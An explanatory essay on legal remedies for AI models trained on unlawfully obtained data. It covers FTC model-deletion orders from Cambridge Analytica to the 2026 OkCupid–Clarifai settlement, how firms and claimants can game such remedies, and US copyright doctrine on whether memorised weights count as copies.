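# Remedies for Unlawfully Trained AI Models: Deterrence, Verification and Gaming

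## What makes a trained model unlawful, and what can be ordered about it?

An AI model is a program that has learned a task, such as recognising faces or writing text, from many examples, called training data. Much of this data comes from people who never agreed to its use, and privacy, copyright and contract law sometimes forbid a company to take it, keep it or train on it. When a company does so anyway, a regulator or court must choose a remedy, which is what it orders the company to do, stop doing or pay. For decades American enforcers relied on fines, destruction of the data and enforceable promises of better conduct. In 2019 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, went further in its case against Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had harvested Facebook users' personal information under false pretences. It ordered the company to destroy both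 the data and any algorithms or equations that "originated, in whole or in part, from" it.

This is model deletion, an order to destroy a tainted model, meaning one that a firm trained wholly or partly on data it unlawfully obtained, kept or used. The FTC has since put similar language into a series of consent orders, settlements that bind a firm without a trial or, usually, an admission. Lawyers also call the remedy algorithmic destruction or algorithmic disgorgement, and Frazier and Lee (2026), in *Scaling Laws*, a podcast episode from August, still use the last of these names. Wilf-Townsend (2025), in *The Deletion Remedy*, avoids it because disgorgement in law means taking from a wrongdoer the profit attributable to the wrong, and somebody has to show that the profit came from the wrong. The FTC's wording requires no such showing, so one unlawful file among millions is enough to require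 the model's deletion.

### The life of a model and its copies

Suppose a developer downloads a library of pirated novels to train a model that writes prose. *Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation* (Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann, 2024) divides the making and use of such a model into eight stages, which different companies may control. Authors write the works. Someone turns the works into digital files, and someone (perhaps a third party) compiles the files into a training dataset. The developer then trains a base model on the dataset, fine-tunes it, and deploys it inside a product. Users generate text with it. The developer rates some of that text and adjusts the model again, which is called alignment.

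The training stage explains most of the legal difficulty. A model consists mainly of weights, the numbers it learns in training, and a large model can have hundreds of billions of them. They start out more or less random. The developer's computers give the model a passage, let it predict the next word, measure the error, and nudge the weights in the direction that would have made the error smaller. They repeat this an enormous number of times. In its simplest form each step is

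$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta \nabla L(\theta_t, x_t)$$

where $\theta_t$ stands for the weights at step $t$, $x_t$ for the passage, $L$ for the error, $\nabla L$ for the direction in which the error grows fastest, and $\eta$ for the size of the nudge. The passage $x_t$ enters the calculation at its own step. Once training ends, the developer can wipe every novel from its disks and the final weights stay exactly as they were.

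The developer also can't just subtract the changes that the novels made to the weights. Each later change depended on weights the novels had already altered, so the novels affected everything the model learned after them. LaLonde, in *Explaining model disgorgement*, compares the problem to getting the butter back out of a baked cake. The clean way to remove the novels' effect is to return to a saved version of the model from before it trained on them and repeat the later training without them. For a large model, that means paying for much of the training twice.

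Some of the training text survives in a model's weights. Wilf-Townsend cites Google researchers who extracted more than 10,000 verbatim training examples from ChatGPT. The model also retains skills learned from the data, which are harder to identify and commercially more valuable, such as a better sense of how prose works or, in a model trained on personal records, an ability to guess the health or politics of people who were never in the records. Blocking the model from reciting training text does not remove these skills.

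Batches of training data vary greatly in how much skill they contribute to a model. *Position* (Utsunomiya, Isonuma and colleagues, 2026), which argues that no later technical fix cures unlawful training, cites research on data valuation in which a small share of high-quality material, such as journalism and books, contributes disproportionately. Wilf-Townsend describes the opposite case, a huge dataset whose unlawful portion is neither large nor distinctive and may have added almost nothing. Both cases surely exist, so a judge who knows that unlawful data influenced a model still doesn't know by how much.

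Copying a file of weights costs next to nothing, while producing one is very expensive. Wilf-Townsend quotes estimates of about $78 million to train OpenAI's GPT-4 and $191 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both models from 2023. Whoever holds a copy of the weights holds, for practical purposes, the model. And by the time a regulator arrives there are usually a lot of copies and relatives:

- checkpoints, which are snapshots of the weights that the developer saves during training and which often work as models in their own right;
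- fine-tuned versions, which the developer or its customers have trained a little further for some special job;
- distilled models, which learn from the outputs of the original (a process called distillation) and never touch the novels at all;
- customers' products, some of which call the model on the developer's servers while others run on weights the customer has downloaded.

A successor model is any later model that a developer builds using a tainted model's weights, its outputs or lessons learned from it. The lessons are easy to overlook, but engineers who have learned which mix of data works will still remember it after they have deleted everything.

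It is unsettled how far the taint should extend through this family of models. Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Copyright Laundering Through the AI Ouroboros*, propose a test for copyright cases. Once a court has found the original model's training unlawful, it would presume that any model "principally derived" from the original is also tainted. That covers a model that started from the original's weights, was merged with them, was distilled from the original, or relied on the original's outputs for a material part of its training data. The developer could rebut the presumption with records of an independent lineage or proof that the taint was really cured. In a system that combines several specialised sub-models, the taint might attach to one of them and not the others. A model that starts from a lawfully trained base and takes in only licensed company data would ordinarily fall outside the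 test.

### Four wrongs

A firm can obtain data unlawfully, keep it too long, use it for a purpose nobody permitted, or build something harmful from lawful data. Each of these wrongs taints a different set of models.

Cambridge Analytica is the standard example of obtaining data unlawfully. It told Facebook users that it did not collect identifiable information, but it did. Obtaining pirated books is another example. In these cases the firm should never have had the data, so every model it trained on the data is tainted from the start.

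When a firm keeps data too long, whether a model is unlawful depends on when it was trained. The FTC charged Amazon with keeping children's voice recordings from its Alexa assistant and deceiving parents about deleting them. If a firm collected recordings lawfully but failed to delete them on time, a model it trained before the deadline may be lawful, while one it trained afterwards is not. Telling them apart requires a log of training runs, which the firm itself keeps.

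Everalbum, a photo-storage app, illustrates the wrong of using data for an unpermitted purpose. The company used some of the photos people stored with it to train face recognition and, the FTC alleged, misled users about their control over this. It also let people believe that closing an account erased their photos, so the case involves late deletion as well. A developer commits the same wrong if it breaches a licence by training a commercial model on data licensed for research only. Utsunomiya and colleagues note that a claim for such a breach can succeed even where copyright does not protect the data.

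Harm from a lawfully built tool is a different problem from unlawful training, but the case of Rite Aid, a US pharmacy chain, has features of both. The FTC objected to how the chain used a face recognition system that misidentified customers as criminals, yet the resulting order required the deletion of models derived from the customers' images. Margot Kaminski, reviewing recent scholarship for Jotwell, a site where law professors discuss new work, follows the legal scholar Christina Lee in treating model deletion as two remedies that work the same way. One looks at where a model's data came from. The other resembles a product recall, which requires a pattern of hazardous defects but not wrongdoing by the maker, and which may involve only a warning label or a repair. A model can be harmful in use without having been trained unlawfully, or the reverse. Remedies for unlawful training address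 how the data was obtained and kept, and the purpose it was used for.

Do these wrongs make the model itself unlawful, or only the act of making it? Utsunomiya and colleagues argue that copyright infringement is complete at the moment of copying, so a later filter cannot undo it, just as returning stolen goods does not undo a theft. That seems right, but it shows only that the act was unlawful. They also argue that the model itself is unlawful, because its weights are stable files from which a machine can recover protected expression, and so meet the US statutory definition of a copy. This second argument is easier to dispute. Mukherjee and Chang quote the copyright scholar Pamela Samuelson, who describes the parameters of the image generator Stable Diffusion as representing concepts in its training images, not the images themselves. Whether a particular model is unlawful presumably depends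 on how much it has memorised.

The case for destroying a model depends partly on whether its weights are an unlawful copy. If they are, the firm commits a continuing wrong by keeping them, and destruction is the ordinary response. If they are not, the model is the proceeds of a past wrong, and the case for destroying it has to rest on deterrence or some continuing harm. In copyright, there is also the prior question of whether unauthorised training infringes at all. Utsunomiya and colleagues assume that it does. Mukherjee and Chang leave room for courts to find that training on lawfully acquired copies is fair use, the US exception for certain unlicensed uses, in which case the training would not make the model unlawful.

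A similar dispute has arisen in European privacy law. In 2024 the Irish regulator asked the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national privacy authorities, for an opinion on AI models. The regulator's questions included when a model counts as anonymous and what follows from unlawful processing during its development (EDPB, 2024).

### What can be ordered, and why

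The available remedies, alone or in combination, are these:

- Data deletion: the firm destroys the unlawful data and keeps the model.
- Model deletion: the firm destroys the tainted model and, under a broad order, whatever else it derived from the data.
- Retraining: the firm rebuilds the model without the unlawful data, at its own expense.
- Output filters: the firm blocks certain responses and leaves the weights alone. (Machine unlearning goes further and changes the weights, so that the model behaves as if the firm had not used the data.)
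- Fines: the firm pays the state.
- Damages: the firm pays the victims, according to their loss or a sum fixed by statute.
- Disgorgement of profit: the firm gives up what it gained from the wrong, even if nobody lost that much.
- Royalties: the firm goes on using the model and pays the owners of the data.
- A ban on use: the firm may not use or sell the product, permanently or for a period. A head-start injunction lasts for as long as the wrong saved the firm.

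No single authority can order all of these remedies. Kaminski notes that a 2021 Supreme Court decision, *AMG Capital Management*, stopped the FTC from using a main provision of its statute to recover past profits, and that model deletion may survive the ruling because it is forward-looking and takes no money. US copyright law explicitly lets a court order the destruction of articles "by means of which" unlawful copies "may be reproduced", and The New York Times has relied on that provision in asking for the destruction of OpenAI's models. For Europe, Fox Rothschild's *What happens if an AI model is developed with unlawfully processed personal data* (2024), a law firm's summary of the EDPB opinion, lists fines, temporary limits on processing, and erasure of part or all of a dataset, or of the model itself. A regulator considering erasing the model has to consider whether erasure is proportionate,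 including whether the firm could retrain the model instead.

A remedy may aim to compensate the people wronged, stop an ongoing harm, or deter similar conduct by this firm and others. Few of the listed remedies do all three. Damages compensate in principle, though US courts often decline to put a monetary value on the loss in privacy cases. A large enough fine deters, but as Wilf-Townsend observes, a firm that has paid it still has reason to keep running a profitable model. Royalties compensate while allowing the use to continue. Deleting the model ends the harm from that model and may deter, but it does not compensate the victims.

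Model deletion can also harm people who did nothing wrong. Kaminski reports Lee's argument that the wrongdoer may be elsewhere in the supply chain, such as the company that assembled the dataset, while customers who built products on the model in good faith suddenly lose them.

### Gaming

Gaming a remedy means complying with its wording, or invoking it, so as to defeat its purpose. Both defendants and claimants can do this.

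The simplest way for a defendant to get around a remedy is to delete the data on request and keep selling the model. Utsunomiya and colleagues argue that a "delete if caught" rule encourages developers to take data without a licence, because doing so is rational if the expected penalty is smaller than the cost of the licence. An order that covers the model is harder to evade, but a developer might train a successor on the tainted model's outputs before destroying the original as instructed. Mukherjee and Chang call the use of such multi-generation pipelines to erase the origin of protected material "copyright laundering", and they present it as a danger that current training methods create. By contrast, a firm that hides a copy of the weights and swears it has none has disobeyed the order, and the difficulty is catching it.

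Claimants can game a deletion order by using it as a threat. Under the FTC's wording, a model must be deleted if any fraction of its data is unlawful, so a claimant who could obtain the same order in a private lawsuit could make a threat unrelated to the size of their own loss. Wilf-Townsend warns that claims that would otherwise be small and easy to settle could turn into bet-the-company litigation. Someone might even leave protected material where a developer's software is likely to collect it, in order to have a claim. If the developer pays to settle, the tainted model stays in service, which deletion was meant to prevent.

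## What has the US Federal Trade Commission ordered, and what became of the models?

Most experience with model deletion comes from the FTC, which used the remedy in about ten cases between November 2019 and January 2025. The orders' deletion wording barely changed over that period. The firms ranged from a bankrupt consultancy to a subsidiary of Amazon, and several had dropped the product or stopped operating before they received the order.

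| Firm and year of order | Alleged wrong | What the firm had to destroy besides the data | Money | Proof of deletion | Firm and model at the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge Analytica, 2019 | Collected Facebook identities after promising not to | "algorithms or equations, that originated, in whole or in part, from" the data | None | Sworn statement | In liquidation since May 2018 |
| Everalbum, 2021 | Misled users about face recognition and kept photos from closed accounts | "models or algorithms developed in whole or in part using" the app's biometric data | None | Sworn statements, then a compliance report | App closed, replacement model already on sale |
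| WW and Kurbo, 2022 | Collected children's data without parents' consent | "models or algorithms developed in whole or in part using" the children's data | $1.5 million | Sworn statement | WW trading, no particular model named |
| Ring, 2023 | Let staff watch customers' videos and neglected security | Models Ring could reasonably identify as built "in whole or in part" from certain old videos, unless "technically infeasible" | $5.8 million | Sworn statement | Trading, videos more than five years old |
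| Edmodo, 2023 | Used schoolchildren's data for advertising | Models developed "in whole or in part" with the data | $6 million, suspended | Reports to the FTC | US service closed in 2022 |
| Rite Aid, 2024 | Ran face recognition that wrongly flagged shoppers | Models derived from shoppers' images | None | Reports to the FTC | In bankruptcy, system off since 2020 |
| Avast, 2024 | Sold browsing histories while promising privacy | Products and algorithms derived from them | $16.5 million | Reports to the FTC | Trading, data subsidiary closed in 2020 |
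| X-Mode, 2024, and Gravy Analytics, 2025 | Sold sensitive location data | Products derived from the data | None | Reports to the FTC | Trading |

### Cambridge Analytica and Everalbum

Cambridge Analytica filed for Chapter 7 bankruptcy, the American procedure for winding up a company, in May 2018, more than a year before the FTC issued its complaint. The company never answered the complaint, and its bankruptcy trustee did not object. Commissioner Noah Phillips therefore treated the FTC's allegations as established facts in *Opinion of the Commission*, the ruling that accompanied the order.

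Aleksandr Kogan, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, built the model. Between 250,000 and 270,000 American Facebook users answered survey questions through his app and gave it access to their profiles. Kogan trained an algorithm to predict their personality from the pages they had liked, then ran it on 50 to 65 million of their friends, who had not answered the questions. His company kept the dataset and licensed the scores to an affiliate of Cambridge Analytica. In 2015 it also supplied the algorithm's training data. So on Phillips's account, the consultancy had mostly bought scores and data. A separate FTC settlement required Kogan to destroy any algorithms derived from the data.

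In December 2015 Facebook demanded that everyone involved delete the data, and Kogan and the affiliate certified that they had done so. Phillips found that other people or companies still held the data, models based on it, or both. The FTC's *Final Order* required a new certification, this time sworn under penalty of perjury, and a list of everyone who had received the data. The company had ten days to delete, but could keep anything a government agency needed. It paid nothing and was already in liquidation, so the order had no business left to damage and matters mainly as the template for later ones.

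The Everalbum case is better documented, because the FTC described each round of training. According to the FTC's *Complaint*, the company compiled four datasets between September 2017 and August 2019 that combined faces from its users' photos with faces from public collections. It tested and discarded the systems it built in autumn 2017 and April 2018. It sent the June 2018 system to a government laboratory, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), for accuracy tests. The August 2019 system went into the company's photo app, Ever, and into the products it sold to businesses under the name Paravision, for purposes such as security and payments.

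The August 2019 system was the most valuable of these and had the strongest claim to consent, since the company had used only photos from users who had switched on face recognition. But the pop-up those users saw offered only to make albums of them and their friends, and did not mention training a product for other companies. The FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order* gave the company 90 days to destroy any model it had developed even partly with biometric information from the app, with no exception for users who had switched on face recognition.

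Paravision had already replaced its model when the FTC proposed its order in January 2021. It had closed Ever in September 2020 and released a new generation of its software the same month. The company said it had trained the new software without Ever data, and that in internal tests error rates were up to 36 per cent lower than in its latest NIST submission. The FTC finalised the order in May 2021. A company representative said the order "reflects a change that has already taken place", according to Biometric Update's *FTC declares facial recognition surveillance tech dangerous, warns against federal privacy pre-emption*.

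The FTC promised to publish Paravision's report on its own compliance, according to Biometric Update's *FTC to publish compliance report on biometric privacy settlement with Paravision*. In that 2022 report, Paravision told the agency that it trained its products only on public datasets, images of consenting employees, and images from foreign suppliers whose contracts required them to obtain consent. It also said it had filed its deletion statements on time. The company seems to have lost an archive of photos and some superseded models under the order. The investigation may have affected it more, since a company that expects an order has good reason to act before the order arrives, and the switch came only months before the settlement.

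### The children's cases

The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) requires a parent's consent before an online service collects personal data from a child under 13. In March 2022 a court approved a $1.5 million settlement with WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, and its subsidiary Kurbo, which the FTC (2022) had accused of collecting children's data illegally. The Justice Department said the companies had marketed a weight-management service to children as young as eight. A law firm's newsletter, *FTC Takes Action Against Company for Collecting Children's Personal Information* (2022), quotes the settlement's deletion clause, which covers models developed even partly with personal information from children in the Kurbo programme. The clause therefore did not affect WW's adult business. It names no particular model, and the companies may not have had one of any value.

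Edmodo, an online classroom platform, closed its American service before the government filed its case. It announced the closure in August 2022, with three weeks' notice, and promised to delete all student data after 22 September. The government filed its complaint, which concerned at least 36 million American children, in May 2023. THE Journal (2023) reported that Edmodo had left only after becoming the target of an investigation. Inside Privacy's *FTC Announces COPPA Settlement Against Ed Tech Provider* says the settlement required Edmodo to destroy models it had developed "in whole or in part" with data it had no valid consent to collect. The court imposed a $6 million penalty and suspended it, the Justice Department announced. Without American customers, Edmodo had little use for a model of American children's behaviour, if it had one, so the investigation probably had more effect than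 the order.

### Ring's exception for infeasible deletion

Ring, Amazon's home-camera subsidiary, still had an active product when the FTC announced the settlement in May 2023. The FTC said Ring would have to delete models and algorithms derived from videos it had unlawfully reviewed. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Stipulated Order for Injunction and Monetary Judgment* (2023) is narrower. It covers only models that Ring built from recordings that were made before March 2018 and that its staff or contractors had reviewed and annotated for research and development. It excludes videos that customers had made public or had expressly consented to give Ring for research.

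The order also covers only models "identified or reasonably identifiable by the Defendant" as having come from those recordings, a qualification that Everalbum's order did not have. Ring must identify these models itself, but only as far as it reasonably can. Under such wording, a company with poor records of its training runs would have less to delete than one with good records.

Ring had 90 days to destroy these models "unless such deletion is technically infeasible". If Ring relied on that exception, its chief executive had to swear a statement that identified the models, certified that deleting them was infeasible and gave a reasonable explanation, with expert advice if necessary. The order does not define infeasibility. Deleting a file is easy, so the exception must refer to something else, perhaps a model so entangled with other systems that Ring could not remove it without breaking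 them. The deletion clause does not require Ring to retrain or retire a model that it certifies it cannot delete.

The exception could well have mattered, because Ring was among the few firms here that might still have been using a tainted model. But the recordings were more than five years old by the time of the order, and Ring had probably retrained some of its systems by then. The order does not disclose which models, if any, remained. Ring also paid $5.8 million, according to EPIC's *FTC Finds Amazon Ring Cameras Responsible for "Egregious Violations of Users' Privacy"* (2023).

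### Rite Aid, Avast and the location brokers

Rite Aid had hardly any model of its own to delete, because the pharmacy chain had bought its face recognition software from outside vendors. Some stores used it to spot people on a watchlist of suspected shoplifters, for which Rite Aid supplied the photos. The company switched the system off in 2020, filed for bankruptcy protection in October 2023 and settled with the FTC that December. Because the software came from vendors, the order required Rite Aid to tell third parties to delete the images and anything they had built from them. It also banned the company from using face recognition for surveillance for five years, which would have restricted a healthy retailer far more than the deletion did. Rite Aid closed its last stores in 2025.

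Avast, an antivirus company, sold customers' browsing histories through a subsidiary, Jumpshot, which it closed in January 2020. Four years later, the FTC ordered Avast to pay $16.5 million and to delete the histories and the products and algorithms derived from them. Because Jumpshot had already closed, the payment was probably the larger loss.

The cases against X-Mode, Gravy Analytics and Mobilewalla concerned the sale of location data from mobile phones, which can show that somebody visited a clinic or a church. Much of what such brokers sell is lists of people sorted by where they have been, rather than models in the usual sense. X-Mode could keep its old data if it obtained consent or made the data anonymous or non-sensitive. The brokers were still operating when the orders came, so they did lose inventory. But a broker can compile new lists from new data far more cheaply than a developer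 can retrain a large model.

Few if any firms in this record had to stop selling a trained model because of an FTC order. The remedy may still have had some effect, since Everalbum and Edmodo both changed course before their settlements, and other firms may have changed how they collect data after reading about these cases. But most of the orders came years after the conduct, which weakens the threat because a firm has time to use up a model's value and replace it.

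### Models the FTC left alone

In 2019 the FTC ordered Cambridge Analytica, which was bankrupt, to destroy whatever it had, but let Facebook and Google, two of the world's largest technology companies, keep their models. It issued its complaint against Cambridge Analytica on 24 July. On the same day Commissioner Rohit Chopra dissented from its settlement with Facebook, which, by Phillips's account, included a $5 billion penalty for deceiving users in breach of an earlier order. Facebook kept its face recognition technology. That September the FTC settled with Google and YouTube over children's data, and they kept the algorithms they had improved with it. The commissioners approved both settlements by three votes to two. In *Statement of Commissioner Rohit Chopra* (2021), issued with the proposed Everalbum order, Chopra criticised the earlier settlements and called the new approach "an important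 course correction".

The FTC announced its settlement over Amazon's voice assistant, Alexa, alongside the Ring settlement, and the Alexa models were almost certainly worth more than anything in Ring's order. The government argued that Amazon had used children's recordings to improve Alexa's recognition of their speech. According to WilmerHale's *FTC Announces Enforcement Actions Against Amazon's Alexa and Ring Divisions* (2023), the proposed order required Amazon to delete inactive child accounts and certain recordings and location data, and prohibited it from using such data to train its algorithms. This restricted future training but left whatever Alexa had already learned in its weights. Amazon paid $25 million, according to SafeWise's *What Amazon's FTC Settlement Means if You Love Ring and Alexa*.

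Two 2025 settlements over children's data did not address models. Cognosphere, which publishes the video game Genshin Impact, agreed in January to pay $20 million and to delete data from children under 13 unless their parents consented. Disney agreed in September to pay $10 million. Christopher Mufarrige, who directs the FTC's Bureau of Consumer Protection, explains in *Prepared Remarks for Venable Advertising Law Symposium* (2026) that Disney had failed to label some of its YouTube videos as made for children, and that YouTube had then collected data from the viewers. The Disney case is weak evidence that the FTC is retreating from deletion orders, because YouTube held the data.

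### The legal footing

Section 5 of the FTC Act prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". Deception, the charge against Cambridge Analytica, requires a misleading statement or omission that is material, meaning likely to affect a consumer's choices. The FTC can bring a case before its own commissioners, who may order a firm to cease and desist, as they did with Cambridge Analytica and Everalbum. It can also ask a federal court for an injunction under Section 13(b), as it did with Ring. In children's cases, the Justice Department may sue on the FTC's behalf. The FTC's proposed *Stipulated Order* (2023) against Edmodo cites Section 13(b), COPPA and another provision of the FTC Act.

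None of these provisions mentions destroying a model. Phillips based the Cambridge Analytica order on older Supreme Court decisions, which allow the FTC to write orders broad enough to prevent practices similar to the one it caught. He described the deletion clause in a single sentence and gave no separate argument for it. A defendant could object that destroying something built in the past punishes the firm and prevents nothing. The FTC could answer that a firm that keeps using a model built by deception keeps profiting from the deception.

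What the FTC orders, and what becomes of the models, matters more since *AMG Capital Management* ended the agency's ability to recover past gains under Section 13(b). To recover money for consumers in an ordinary Section 5 case, the FTC must now usually win an administrative order and then sue under Section 19. Ring agreed to a money judgment in court, so neither side had to go through that two-stage process.

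The FTC also cannot fine most firms for a first breach of Section 5. Chopra blamed the commissioners, who had settled scores of cases about deceptive data practices but never restated their conclusions as a formal rule under Section 18 of the Act. Breaking such a rule would carry penalties from the first offence. The FTC can seek penalties when a firm breaks a specific rule, as in the COPPA cases, or violates an earlier order, as Facebook did. Everalbum, a first offender, paid nothing in 2021, and deletion was about the only way the FTC could take anything of value from it. Biometric Update put the penalty for breaking Everalbum's new order at $43,280 per violation.

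No defendant in these cases fought the remedy in court. Cambridge Analytica defaulted, Everalbum gave up its right to judicial review, and Ring waived its right to appeal. A judge entered the Ring order, but on terms both sides had already agreed to. The FTC's power to impose model deletion on a large developer that refuses to settle remains untested. Such a developer would presumably also argue that the remedy is disproportionate to the wrong.

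### OkCupid, Clarifai and the retreat from deletion

The FTC had another chance to use the remedy in March 2026, in a case centred on the face recognition company Clarifai. In 2014 Clarifai's founder, Matthew Zeiler, wrote to Maxwell Krohn, a co-founder of the dating site OkCupid, that his company was collecting data and had realised that OkCupid "must have a HUGE amount of awesome data for this". OkCupid's founders were investors in Clarifai. The site gave Clarifai nearly three million user photos, along with demographic and location data (The Next Web, *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos*, 2026). There was no formal agreement, and Clarifai could use the data however it liked. OkCupid did not tell its users or let them opt out, and its privacy policy ruled out such sharing.

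The FTC began investigating after The New York Times wrote about the arrangement in 2019. The agency alleged that OkCupid and its parent, Match Group, had tried to obscure the relationship when the newspaper asked about it. It announced a settlement on 30 March 2026, about twelve years after the transfer. The proposed order bars the two companies from misrepresenting their data practices for 20 years. They admitted no wrongdoing, and they paid no fine because this was a first offence under Section 5. The settlement did not require anyone to delete photos or models, and it imposed no continuing compliance programme.

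The FTC did not accuse Clarifai of anything. Clarifai had asked for the photos, but it had made no promise to OkCupid's users, and a deception case is about the broken promise. OkCupid had broken its promise but did not hold the model. The FTC had faced a similar problem with Rite Aid and ordered the retailer to instruct its suppliers to delete. It could have asked OkCupid to do the same with Clarifai.

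Clarifai reported that it had deleted the material anyway. According to PetaPixel's *AI Facial Recognition Firm Deletes Millions of OkCupid User Photos*, which cites Reuters, Clarifai certified to the FTC on 7 April that it had deleted the photo data. On 16 April it told the office of Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, that it had also destroyed any models built with the photos and had passed nothing on to other companies. The Next Web's headline combines the two statements, but in PetaPixel's account the claim about models went only to Trahan's office and was not part of the certification to the FTC.

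The difference matters because no order binds Clarifai. Making a false statement to a federal agency is a crime, but the FTC could not treat either statement as a breach of an order, and it has no right to compliance reports or inspections. Clarifai did not disclose how long the models had been in use, and "any models" leaves unclear how many there were and whether the company still used them. An image recognition model from 2014 would have little commercial value by 2026, so a company that had trained on the photos early and since replaced those models would lose little by deleting them. Trahan called the deletion "a step in the right direction" and argued that the FTC should have insisted on more.

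Mark Meador, an FTC commissioner, explained the agency's thinking at a privacy conference on the day of the settlement. He said deletion of data and algorithms was among "the more extreme measures". All options remained on the table, he said, but "the remedy needs to actually solve the problem". Hughes and Whitford (2026), in *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies*, contrast this with the years when Lina Khan chaired the agency and its privacy settlements commonly required deletion. Meador's test might still favour deletion where the problem is a tainted model still in use.

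Other officials' policies point the same way, though less directly. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 told the FTC to review its existing orders and seek to modify or set aside any that "unduly burden AI innovation". In December 2025 the FTC set aside its order barring Rytr, an AI writing company, from offering a service for generating customer reviews. That order did not concern unlawful training data. *A Look at the FTC's Current Approach to AI Regulation* (DiResta, 2026) treats the reversal as a sign that the agency now wants a concrete legal violation before it restricts an AI product. A firm still bound by a model-deletion order could ask for similar relief. It would not get back a model it had already destroyed, but it might escape the reporting duties and limits on future conduct, which typically last 20 years.

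Mufarrige's remarks of March 2026 could matter more in the long run. Speaking for himself, he argued that privacy is often a secondary consideration for consumers, so promises about it may be less likely to be material. In 2019, Phillips had presumed that Cambridge Analytica's promise was material because it was explicit. He found support in the company's conduct, since it had added the false promise after learning that half the survey participants had at first refused access to their profiles. If the FTC becomes harder to persuade on materiality, fewer privacy cases will reach a remedy.

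DiResta's August 2026 survey covers enforcement up to that summer, and none of the settlements it describes requires a firm to destroy a model. Most concern false claims about what AI products can do. In one, which involved no unlawfully trained model, the FTC alleged that three companies had sold an advertising service that supposedly listened to people's conversations through their devices, when they were really reselling email lists.

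## What have copyright courts and data protection authorities ordered?

As of December 2026, no court or authority appears to have forced a developer to destroy a large general-purpose model, the kind that can write, translate and program. The firms that received the FTC's deletion orders had, at most, specialised models. Copyright owners and European privacy regulators have pursued much larger developers under laws that explicitly provide for destruction or erasure. So far they have mostly obtained money, promises about data, or orders that developers ignored or persuaded a court to overturn.

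### What US copyright law allows

Section 503(b) of the US Copyright Act lets a court order the destruction "or other reasonable disposition" of infringing copies, and of articles used to reproduce them, as part of its final judgment. The articles it lists, such as plates, moulds, masters, tapes and film negatives, come from an older industry.

A copyright owner could argue that this section covers a language model on two grounds. If the weights contain the owner's text, the model is itself an infringing copy. If they don't, but the model has reproduced the text in an answer, the answer is the infringing copy and the model is like the printing plate that made it. A developer would reply that a model that also produces millions of lawful answers is more like a photocopier, and that an output filter would stop the copying at far lower cost.

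Under the section, a court "may" order destruction, so the judge has discretion. The Supreme Court's decision in *eBay v. MercExchange* (2006), a patent case, is the main guide to how judges use similar discretion over injunctions. A plaintiff who has won on liability must still show that it has suffered irreparable injury, that money would not make up for it, that the balance of hardships favours an injunction, and that an injunction would not harm the public interest. Appeals courts have applied this test to copyright cases. It is less settled whether the test also governs destruction, but a judge who refused to ban the use of a model would have little reason to order its destruction.

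An author suing a large developer would struggle with at least two of the factors. Publishers now license their archives to AI companies, which suggests money is an adequate remedy. Withdrawing a model because of one book among millions would also harm the developer and its customers far more than it would help the author. In a concurring opinion in *eBay*, Justice Anthony Kennedy wrote that damages may well suffice where the patented invention is a small component of a product and the plaintiff wants an injunction mainly for bargaining leverage.

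Most copyright plaintiffs therefore seek statutory damages, which do not require proof of loss. Under section 504(c), a court can award between $750 and $30,000 for each infringed work, up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful, and as little as $200 if it was innocent. To qualify, an American author must usually have registered the work before the infringement or within three months of publication. The award depends on the number of works infringed, not on how many copies the defendant made or what the model earned. A developer that infringed 500,000 registered books faces at least $375 million unless the infringement was innocent, while one that infringed 100 faces at most $15 million, even if its model earned far more.

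### Whether the weights are a copy

In US copyright law, a copy is a stable object from which a person or machine can recover the work. Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic “Copies” in Generative AI Models*, expect courts to apply this definition functionally. On their reading, a model contains a copy of a work only if someone can extract the work from it with relatively little effort. Lemley, a law professor at Stanford, has represented AI developers, including Anthropic, in several copyright cases, though a different conclusion would suit developers better.

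The argument rests on experiments in which researchers give a model 50 tokens (words or pieces of words) from a book and calculate the probability that it will continue with exactly the next 50. That probability is the product of the probabilities the model assigns to each correct token in turn:

$$p = \prod_{i=51}^{100} P(t_i \mid t_1, \dots, t_{i-1})$$

In Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, this figure exceeded 95% throughout *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* and *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. Given a short opening passage, the model reproduced the whole Harry Potter book nearly word for word every time. Meta had also trained on Richard Kadrey's fantasy novel *Sandman Slim*, but the same procedure with that book produced a different text about some of the same characters.

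The model reproduces passages from other works only about once in a thousand attempts. That is still far too often to be chance, since the researchers measured probabilities of $10^{-16}$ or less for comparable books the model had not trained on. A probability of one in a thousand over 50 tokens means that the model gives the correct token a probability of about 87% at a typical step, since $0.87^{50}$ is roughly 0.001. If no other continuation is as likely, software that searches for the most probable text will return the book's text every time. Where a passage takes hundreds or thousands of random attempts to extract, Lemley and Cooper tentatively conclude that the model probably holds no legal copy, because it generates the passage on the spot, as it does its other answers.

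This test is stricter than the one Cooper and Grimmelmann (2024) proposed in *The Files are in the Computer*. They argued that memorised text is in the model however often the model outputs it, and that the probability of generating it need only be high enough to rule out coincidence. The later article accepts this as a test of memorisation but not of copying, because the law requires a copy to last for more than a moment.

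If the weights contain a copy, the model infringes even if nobody prompts it for the text, unless the developer has a defence. Anyone who duplicates the model also duplicates the text, so a developer that lets the public download its weights risks more liability than one that keeps them on its own servers. Lemley and Cooper think that makes little sense as policy. They add that the developer could still argue that the copy is too hard to reach to matter, or that it is fair use. They also see good reasons of fairness not to destroy models.

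Proof also takes a lot of computing. The researchers used more than a year of GPU time to test Llama models on about 0.1% of the books in one pirated collection. A bestselling author can probably show that a model holds their book. Most other authors in the dataset probably can't, either because the model did not memorise their work or because nobody has tested for it.

Courts in Germany and England have reached opposite results on this question. In November 2025 the Munich Regional Court ruled against OpenAI in a case brought by GEMA, a German society that collects royalties for songwriters. Simple prompts had led OpenAI's models to reproduce the lyrics of nine well-known songs almost unchanged. The court held that the models contained copies of the lyrics and that the German exception for text and data mining did not excuse them. It ordered OpenAI to stop storing the lyrics in its models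 and reproducing them in answers, and held it liable for damages. The court did not order the destruction of any model, but OpenAI could hardly stop storing the lyrics without changing the weights or withdrawing the models. OpenAI could appeal the first-instance ruling.

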